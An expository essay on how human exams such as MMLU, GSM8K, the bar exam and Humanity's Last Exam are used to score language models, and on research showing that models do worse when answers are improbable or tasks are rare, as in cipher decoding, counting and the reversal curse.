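# Human Exams as Tests of Language Models: What MMLU, GSM8K and Similar Benchmarks Show and What They Miss

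## Why language models are given human exams, and the argument against relying on them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Almost any task can be written as a request, so the same model can translate a letter or find the fault in a program. That breadth makes models hard to measure, since nobody can test everything that people might ask of them. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by borrowing exam questions. Schools and licensing boards already had many questions with agreed answers and records of how well people do on them. From the late 2010s, researchers turned such questions into benchmarks, which are standard test sets for scoring and ranking models. Other benchmarks contain new questions modelled on the old ones. A result such as 86%, or the 90th percentile, is quick to compute, and anyone who has taken an exam has a sense of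 what it means. People disagree about whether it means the same for a model as for a person, and much of the disagreement concerns how developers train these models.

### How developers train a language model

Training begins with a huge collection of text, much of it from the Internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over the whole collection, this lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which would reach zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. This process is called next-token prediction, or loosely next-word prediction, and this stage of training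 is called pretraining. Nobody labels the text by subject or marks which sentences are true. A model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" because sentences of this kind occurred in its training text. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question. Developers therefore add later training stages. One is instruction tuning, in which they train the model on examples of requests and good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes it as the simplest way to adapt a language model to a desired set of tasks. The objective is still to predict the next token, but on text that the developers have chosen.

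In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces whole answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the scores came from a second model. Human labellers compared the model's outputs, and researchers trained the second model to predict which output the labellers would prefer. Developers have since also used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, which produces reasoning models that work through intermediate steps before they answer.

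In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that both versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining. This may not be true of newer models. In its launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model, OpenAI lists reinforcement learning and alignment work alongside pretraining, without saying what each contributed.

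### MMLU and GSM8K

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of two benchmarks that come up often in the argument over exams. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admission, and for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. One mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the right answer is 76. The 75 is presumably there for people who subtract 25 from 100 and forget to count both ends.

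In the original MMLU scoring, the researchers gave the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new question and the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest as the model's choice, so each answer was a single step of next-token prediction.

The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU, while the three smaller versions were close to chance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the results of the top 5% of real test-takers where these were available and on educated guesses elsewhere. They expected the test to remain a target for a long time. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. Leading models passed 90% in 2024, and MMLU was then saturated, meaning that the best models' scores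 were too high to distinguish between them.

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school-level mathematics problems written for the dataset, not set by schools. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write the problems and set aside about 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes how one contractor wrote a problem, others solved it, and it went into the set only if the answers matched. In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, 48 + 24 = 72. Only the final number counts towards the score, so a solution that reaches it by bad reasoning also passes.

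The early results were poor. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, trained further on the GSM8K training problems, solved 20.6% of the test problems, and only 5.2% when it had to give the answer without written steps. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to the way models write one token after another. A model cannot correct its earlier errors, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes impossible to recover. Using a naive extrapolation, they estimated that a model trained this way would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the full-size GPT-3 had. Seventeen months later, GPT-4 solved 92.0%, writing out its steps. OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, which makes the score hard to compare with earlier ones. Still, the score left little room for improvement, since Cobbe and colleagues had estimated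 that up to 2% of the problems contain errors.

### GPT-4's exam results and Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI also gave GPT-4 simulated versions of real exams, and these results did more than the benchmark scores to make exams a public measure of AI. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers. OpenAI placed this score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with about the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination.

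GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depends on who it is compared with. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martínez that puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of those who sat the exam in July, but at only the 15th percentile among qualified attorneys on the written parts. The rest of OpenAI's table got less attention. GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for younger school pupils, it scored no higher than the 12th percentile, a figure OpenAI had to extrapolate. It scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature.

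Once models were scoring near the maximum on older tests, researchers wrote a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam appeared online in early 2025, and the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, drawn in part by a $500,000 prize fund. The organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and discarded those the models could answer. About 13,000 questions remained, and after expert review 2,500 made up the public exam. They include translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird supports. No single person could pass the exam, though it has a conventional format of short questions with one right answer each. The organisers expected a high score to demonstrate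 expert performance on questions of this kind, but not to suggest by itself that a model could do research on its own.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers acknowledged that these first scores were low partly because they had selected questions that models of that generation got wrong. By January 2026 the record had risen to 38.3%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), and by August the best result on the leaderboard Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* was 55.5%. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, replaced the exam in its main index with a refined set of 1,000 of its questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered 68% of these correctly, with 78% on the questions that call for reasoning and 58% on those that call for knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*,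 the firm's account of its methods, now lists the full exam as a legacy evaluation, alongside a harder version of MMLU.

### The argument from the training task

About half a year after GPT-4's exam results, a group at Princeton objected to the whole practice. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, drew a diagram of two overlapping circles, one for the properties of people and one for those of language models. (Autoregression is the production of each word from the words before it.) The overlap holds what people and models share. The rest of the model's circle, which they marked with dots, holds what is peculiar to models. Tests made for people, they argued, risk finding only the overlap. Laid out step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

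1. The problem that shaped a system leaves marks on what the system does well and badly.
2. For a language model, the training task, the training text and the architecture define that problem. It is to predict the next word of Internet text with a neural network.
3. Other pressures shaped people. People and models will therefore share some properties and differ in others.
4. Exams for people bring out the kinds of mistake that people are liable to make.
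5. A high exam score is therefore evidence about the overlap, and it can leave weaknesses peculiar to models out of sight.
6. To find those weaknesses, researchers should work out where next-word prediction pulls against the task at hand, and test there.

The support for premise 1 is partly analogy. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and have to find them again, do better than the related scrub jays on tests of spatial memory. People get lower back pain because they walk upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. McCoy and colleagues grant that such explanations can mislead in biology and will not account for everything in language models. The stronger support comes from predictions they tested. For instance, they predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4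 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

Premise 2 is now the most dated. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning for later work because they conjectured that pretraining, which is much longer, does more to shape a model. GPT-4 scored equally well on exams before and after the training that followed pretraining, which fits that conjecture. But a reasoning model has also been trained to solve a second problem, earning reward for its answers. Their method would apply equally well to that problem, though it might give different predictions.

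Premise 5 is somewhat too broad, because exams can expose weaknesses unlike those of people when someone reads the results subject by subject. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended MMLU as "ideal for identifying a model's blind spots". They found that GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine and 29.9% in elementary mathematics, though hardly any student learns college medicine first. The gap between GPT-4's results on the SAT and the AMC 10 hints at a similar unevenness. Exams cannot reveal a weakness that no question tests, and a single overall score hides many of the others.

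McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others of equal complexity, not that models are incapable of the harder ones. They could therefore use plain prompts, without the techniques that raise accuracy, because both sides of each comparison got the same treatment and only the difference mattered. Limiting the claim in this way also makes it hard to refute. If a better model or prompt brings both tasks to 100%, the difference can no longer be seen, and on their account any other setting in which it still appears counts in their favour. That is reasonable for a claim about what shaped the models, but a difference that appears only under unfavourable conditions matters much less to someone deciding whether to rely on a current model.

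### What a pass means in a person and in a model

Exam results can also be questioned without finding any strange failure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written within weeks of GPT-4's release, made two complaints about the bar exam result and others like it. One was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. They cited a finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, but none out of ten recent ones. In their own trials, it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, about when its training data ended. OpenAI's official Codeforces result, a rating below the 5th percentile, was sound because it was based on recent problems. For most other exams, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no clean way to separate old questions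 from new.

The deeper objection would hold even if every question were new to the model. People who pass a bar exam have had to learn reasoning skills that they later use at work, so an employer can draw conclusions from a pass. A language model has read so many similar questions that it may be able to pass with shallower reasoning. Bar exams also reward subject knowledge more than practical skill, and knowledge is where language models are strongest. Passing the exam therefore may not predict how well a model would do the job, though it does so reasonably well for people. The University of Sydney article makes a similar argument about Humanity's Last Exam, that people gain understanding by studying for a test, while optimising a model for a test only makes it better at that test.

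Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems right as a warning against automatically inferring other abilities from exam scores, but as a description of models it went beyond the evidence of the time. They had no measurements of GPT-4 doing legal work, and a model might have a lawyer's skills for reasons unrelated to how lawyers acquire them. Researchers can measure whether exam scores correlate with other abilities in models.

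### Three readings, and the idea of construct validity

Objections to exams come in at least three strengths, which are easily confused. The mildest is that exams are incomplete, because a model can pass them and still have serious weaknesses they don't test. A stronger objection adds that these gaps are predictable from the training task, so someone who thinks hard about next-token prediction can say in advance where a model will fail. McCoy and colleagues defend both. The harshest objection is that exam scores measure no real ability in models at all. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when their subtitle calls human benchmarks "meaningless for bots", though the body of their essay mostly supports the weaker claim that scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do professional work.

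Different evidence bears on each of the three readings. One serious failure by a model with top marks is enough to show that exams are incomplete, but not that next-token prediction is to blame, because the failure could also come from later training or a badly made test. If models with higher exam scores also do better at quite different tasks, that is strong evidence against the harshest reading but doesn't affect the other two.

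Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which questionnaires can measure only indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the idea from the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that tests designed for people lack construct validity when applied to models. Comparing people with models also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups.

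For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, even though the reviewers counted evidence as modest as a remark that the tasks came from real use. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because the review left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper and two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately well.

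Some of its examples are about human exams. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good AIME score would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Examiners also do not normally ask the same question several times in different words, since a person who understands it once will usually understand it again. Language models are known to be less reliable when a question is reworded. Both examples fit premise 4 above, because the examiners left out something they had no reason to test in people.

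Bean and colleagues also went through GSM8K in detail and judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade school mathematics problems, although contamination has probably pushed scores up over time. They wanted more clarity where people read those scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. On that view the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one, which is more useful than a verdict on exams as a whole. It also means that the argument has to go case by case, and each case raises the same four questions:

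1. Do exams miss the failure? If an ordinary exam would have revealed it, it is no argument against exams.
2. Does next-token prediction cause it? Later training, the grading rules or mistakes in the test may explain it better.
3. Do people share it? McCoy and colleagues ran their tests on models only, and they suspect that people show most of the same effects to a lesser degree.
4. Does it persist in current models? Their experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 are both far more capable and differently trained.

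## Ciphers, word reversal and counting: failures predicted from next-word prediction

McCoy and colleagues worked out where language models should fail before they tested any. The tasks were decoding a simple cipher, restoring a reversed sentence and counting a row of letters. Each has a fixed procedure that gives the right answer whatever the words are, so someone who has mastered it should do about as well on a strange sentence as on an ordinary one. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse on the strange one.

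### How an improbable answer can lose

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The best-known version, Rot-13, uses a shift of 13. People on puzzle forums post hints in it so that nobody reads them by accident. The reader decodes a message by shifting each letter back.

Suppose that a model looks for the most probable output given the input. Bayes' rule, a basic result about probabilities, splits that quantity up:

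P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so it cannot change their ranking. The model in effect searches for the output that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, is how well a candidate message fits the coded text. The second, the prior, is how probable the message is as English, whatever the code.

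The prior should make no difference in rot-13, because only one message fits a given coded text. The true likelihood is 1 for that message and 0 for every other, and zero times any prior is zero. But a neural network learns its estimates from examples, and they are seldom exactly zero. When several candidates have a likelihood above zero, the prior can determine which one the model chooses.

Suppose, for illustration, that the correct message is an odd sentence with prior p, and the model's likelihood for it is 0.9. A wrong but ordinary sentence has a likelihood of only 0.01 but is 1,000 times more probable as English.

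- Correct sentence: 0.9 × p = 0.9p
- Wrong sentence: 0.01 × 1,000p = 10p

The wrong sentence scores about 11 times higher than the correct one, although the correct one fits the code 90 times better. If the likelihood of the wrong sentence fell to 0.00001, its score would drop to 0.01p, and the correct sentence would score 90 times higher. The two scores would be equal at a likelihood of 0.0009. So the effect depends on how precisely the model has learned the task, and a model that had learned it precisely enough would show no effect.

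People also rely on the prior when they read bad handwriting, and with ordinary messages this corrects more misreadings than it causes. It does harm when the message is unusual and the coded text contains everything needed to decode it.

McCoy and colleagues base their claim on the problem that a model is trained to solve. They expect the model to behave roughly as if it computed the two factors separately, but they don't suppose that it actually does. The same reasoning led them to two more predictions. A model should do worse on a rare task than on an equally complex common one, because it has had less training on the rare task and its likelihoods will be less precise. Improbable inputs should also cause errors, but only sometimes, because a network can often handle inputs that it wasn't trained on.

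### Ordinary, odd and scrambled sentences

The 2023 experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In 2024 McCoy, Yao and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*.

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers began with 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices. For a second set, a language model replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones. For a third, the researchers shuffled the words of the second set, leaving the first and last in place. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In rot-13 all three look like gibberish, so the inputs are about equally improbable and only the answers differ in probability.

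The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in the 2023 experiments, including some for the other two predictions.

| What varied | Task | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (scrambled) |
| | Restoring a reversed sentence | 97% (ordinary) | 53% (scrambled) |
| | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% (ordinary) | 28% (scrambled) |
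| | Swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before | 83% (ordinary) | 2% (scrambled) |
| | Making an acronym | 76% (common word) | 67% (rare word) |
| Frequency of the task | Decoding a shift cipher | 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| | Making an acronym | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| | Sorting words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| | Applying a formula | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (arbitrary formula) |
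| Probability of the input | Encoding into rot-13 | 21% (ordinary sentence) | 11% (scrambled) |
| | Giving a birthday | 99% (famous person) | 23% (obscure person) |

McCoy and colleagues found that answer probability had a statistically significant effect in all but two combinations of the five models and the tasks. Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, so there was nothing to compare, and Claude 3 made acronyms about equally well from common and rare words. The large drop in the article-swapping task is harder to interpret because the input and the answer consist of nearly the same words in nearly the same order, so both become improbable together. Further experiments suggested that the answer's low probability was the main cause, but did not settle the question.

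The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. If a model has learned a cipher fairly well, its wrong answers should usually be only a letter or two away from the right one. McCoy and colleagues tested this by changing one word in an ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible word, so that one correct answer contained the phrase "of their owl". GPT-4 wrote "own" instead, and in another sentence it changed "otters" to "others". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

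If a model has hardly learned a cipher, the likelihoods are nearly useless and its output should depend mostly on the prior. GPT-4 almost never decoded a shift of 10 correctly. Its answers were on average 68 single-character edits from the correct text, compared with about 3 for rot-13, and some were famous quotations. It decoded one message about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

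The general probability of words in English does not explain every mistake. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption" and "city council" as "code breaker", although the wrong answers are less common in English than the right ones. McCoy and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made related words more probable in the answer. That is still an effect of probability, but not the one they had set out to test.

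The researchers also used counting tasks, which let them vary the answer without using odd sentences. They asked the models to count lists of between 1 and 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which are the numbers people write most, rather than falling steadily as it would if length alone made the task harder. GPT-4 answered 30 when shown either 30 letters or 29. For lists of words, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with how common the number is in web text and 0.70 with the number's size.

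Small numbers are also common ones, so correlations alone can't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of frequency. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared numbers that are at least twice as common as their close neighbours with those neighbours, so that both groups had the same average size. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. People also favour round numbers when they guess the size of a crowd, but they can count 29 letters if asked to.

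### Common and rare versions of the same task

Some of the 25 possible shift ciphers are far more common in web text than others. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and forums use 13. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on all 22 of the less common shifts. It is hard to explain why a shift of 2 would be much harder than shifts of 1 and 3 unless difficulty depends on practice.

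Accuracy does not always follow a shift's frequency. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have a different mix of documents than C4. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers, while rot-13 appears mostly in forum posts. Claude 3's accuracy still peaked at 13, but it also decoded some rare shifts well, so it may have learned something closer to a general procedure.

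For other pairs, the researchers had to make sure that the rare version was not simply harder. The children's game Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "-ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". As the rare version, they invented "Boar Etruscan", which adds "-uv" instead. GPT-4 converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin correctly and 13% into Boar Etruscan.

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was far better at sorting in alphabetical order. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both, at 82% and 80%. This suggests that the difficulty of going backwards does not alone explain the gap in alphabetical sorting.

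McCoy and colleagues compared the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, (9/5)x + 32, with (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. They first gave both formulas the same inputs, so the answers differed and might have differed in probability. When they matched the answers instead, GPT-4 scored 44% on the temperature formula and still 0% on the other. Telling it that the common formula converts temperatures raised its accuracy, which suggests that its skill was partly tied to the context in which it had learned the formula. Puzzlingly, adding a sentence with no information about the task also raised its accuracy.

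These results are strong evidence that the training text matters. They are weaker evidence about the role of next-word prediction, since nearly any learner does better with more practice. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and would expect any system that learns statistically to be sensitive to how common a task is, and any system that models text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. They focus on next-word prediction because it is central to current language models, and they have not ruled out other ways of training on text.

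### Improbable inputs, birthdays and spelling

The third prediction was that improbable inputs would affect accuracy less reliably than improbable answers, and the effects of input probability were weak and mixed. GPT-4 encoded ordinary sentences into rot-13 correctly 21% of the time and scrambled ones 11% of the time. McCoy and colleagues found no significant effect of input probability when GPT-4 reversed sentences, encoded Pig Latin or made acronyms. Some effects in counting were the opposite of those predicted. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, though letters were supposed to be more probable and therefore easier.

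Comparing encoding with decoding provides better evidence for the prediction. Rot-13 shifts each letter by 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. With ordinary sentences, however, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly and encoded only 21%. Only encoding requires it to output improbable text. Sentence reversal is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 86% when it was a reversed one.

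Birthdays are the exception that McCoy and colleagues had predicted. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model can give the date only if it learned it in training. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most in web text and 23% of the time for those mentioned least. This is a clear finding about models, but it is weak support for the idea that exams miss certain kinds of failure. People also know more about celebrities than about obscure athletes, and any quiz with enough obscure questions would reveal the gap.

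Tokenisation is a rival explanation for the failures on letter tasks, because models take in tokens and may not have direct access to individual letters. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%, so both had the information about letters, although spelling a word is easier than shifting all of its letters at once.

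Two results give better reasons to doubt that tokenisation explains the gaps. Reversing a sentence and swapping articles involve only whole words, yet both tasks show large effects. Ciphers with shifts of 2 and 3 produce similarly broken-up text, but GPT-4 could decode only one of them. Tokenisation may well have lowered all the scores without causing the differences between them.

### A reasoning model, and the lack of later tests

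GPT-4 answered without working through the problems first. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 a selection of the same tasks. It did much better overall, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

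By one measure, the effect had not shrunk. The gap between the best and worst cases was 45 percentage points for o1, compared with 38 for GPT-4. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because its scores were so low that they left less room for a gap. Still, o1's gains were far from even, and it failed more than half the time on scrambled sentences, which an exam of ordinary messages would leave out.

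The difference between common and rare tasks shrank a great deal. GPT-4 had scored 76% on acronyms from first letters and 3% on acronyms from second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores that high could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 still sorted better into alphabetical than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shift ciphers of 13 and 12 about equally well when the sentences were ordinary, but did better with 13 when they were improbable.

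OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it took. o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common ones, even though accuracy was almost identical. On the other three pairs of tasks, token use was about the same. The extra tokens seem to show difficulty that accuracy no longer reveals. They can also count as a success, because a system that works longer on an unfamiliar case and gets it right is doing what people would want.

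The study cannot show which stage of o1's training caused the remaining effect. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model might favour probable text when it writes its reasoning, when it chooses between lines of reasoning, or both. They originally focused on next-word prediction, but now conclude that an account of a model has to consider every kind of training it has had.

A short literature search in December 2026 found no repeat of the sentence experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the most recent direct evidence comes from a preview model more than two years old. It is unknown whether the effect persists in today's leading models. The arithmetic above suggests that it could disappear if they have learned the ciphers precisely enough.

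*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks with a single right answer, such as replacing letters and adding numbers. The chance of getting the whole answer right was high for short answers but fell steeply beyond a certain length. Long mechanical tasks are therefore a weakness of 2025 models, though people also make more slips in longer tasks. The experiments varied length and not probability, so they don't directly test whether next-word prediction explains the failures.

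Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tested models on unfamiliar tasks using randomly generated artificial languages, each with rules that a machine with three internal states could apply. In one task, the model was given a string of letters, each followed by a 0 or 1, and had to supply the final 0 or 1. GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time. A simple program that finds an earlier occurrence of the last few characters and copies what followed them scored 93.5%.

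When Gupta and colleagues told GPT-5 about the three-state machine and asked it to reason step by step, it scored 96.7%, about the same as an exhaustive search through all possible machines. GPT-5 could evidently handle the rules, but it did badly at working out from examples alone what kind of problem it faced. That fits the idea that rare tasks are harder, but a randomly drawn language is unfamiliar in every respect, and the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-5 gives a probable answer in place of an improbable one.

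Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured a prior more or less directly. They showed three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings hid no message, so no shift was a better answer than any other, but all three models favoured some shifts. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters strongly preferred one shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect Caesar's traditional shift of 3. The preferences differed between models. The experiment did not measure how well the models decode. It shows that small recent models can have the kind of bias the derivation assumes, but not whether large models still act on it.

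### The reversal curse

Language models also often fail when asked about a fact in the opposite order from the training text. Berglund and colleagues reported this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that learn that Alice's husband is Bob but often cannot answer who Bob's wife is. When Ma and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on facts in one order only, its success rate in the other order was close to zero.

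People often summarise the reversal curse as "a model that learns 'A is B' does not learn 'B is A'". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against taking that literally, because many true statements don't hold in reverse. For example, every surgeon is a doctor, but not every doctor is a surgeon. A fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as "husband of" and "wife of".

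Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is", but it doesn't require the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this account. It used a controlled set of facts to separate word order from the meaning of the relation, and found that the failures were not caused by an inability to understand inverse relations. When the training text included both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly the same.

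The evidence about causes is better here than in the cipher experiments, because researchers changed the training and the failure shrank. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, are less prone to this failure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that such training helps only if it makes the model predict the name it will later have to supply. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. A model may therefore score better on reversed questions without treating "Alice is married to Bob" and "Bob is married to Alice" as the same fact, as a person would.

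Ma and colleagues kept ordinary left-to-right prediction but changed the training data, and raised their model's success rate on reversed questions to 50%. This is evidence against the view that next-token prediction makes the curse unavoidable. All these remedies come from research on small or specially trained models, and the December 2026 search found no test of the curse on that year's leading models. Ordinary exams probably would not reveal it anyway, because the facts they test usually appear in both orders in web text.

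### Were the tests fair?

McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that they expected to be hard for models, because if a model gets everything right, there are no differences to compare. This choice doesn't bias a comparison between two versions of the same task, but it does mean that their results can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

They point out that a cipher test made from natural sentences would miss the effect, since improbable sentences are rare in natural text. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU are even less likely to reveal it, because every answer is a single letter. Most users seldom encounter the weakness either, because they rarely need improbable text. The people most at risk need an exact copy of something unusual, such as a surname or a quotation with a mistake in it. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decoding problems, models often got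 names wrong. Names are hard to guess from the words around them, so the errors fit the prediction, although the problems did not vary the probability of the text as such.

The prompts are a more serious problem for anyone who reads the scores as a measure of ability, because McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an immediate answer. In one of their examples, a pencil costs $2 more than a pen, and together they cost $2.50. GPT-4 said the pen costs $1.25 when it had to answer before explaining, but gave the correct price, $0.25, when it explained first. It also decoded shift ciphers much better when told to write out its steps, though its encoding seemed to get worse. Common shifts and probable sentences remained easier, so the prompts did not create that pattern, but they did make GPT-4 look less able than it was.

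Results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, are similar. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it correctly decoded one message shifted by 6 letters after listing what each letter stood for, but got an encoding task wrong when it skipped that step. With a shift of 12, it decoded at most 36% of natural texts exactly.

In principle, tools remove the difficulty. A few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher, and McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better when it ran code. They take this as support for their argument, which predicts that next-word prediction will do poorly on such tasks and that a program will not. This is a fair point about what shaped the model, but for someone choosing a product, the combined performance of model and tool matters more, and the combination may not have this weakness.

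But a tool helps only when the model calls it. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues took fifteen questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, on counting, article swapping and a shift of 10, and asked it to rate how difficult it found each one from 1 to 10. It gave every question a 1, the easiest rating. A model that rates the questions it fails as easy has no obvious reason to use a program for them, though current models may be better at judging difficulty.

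People are also worse at unfamiliar tasks, read improbable sentences more slowly, and sometimes correct odd sentences without noticing. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding a message about "a bridge of their owl" would often write "own" too. So people and models err in the same direction, though the size of the effect might differ.

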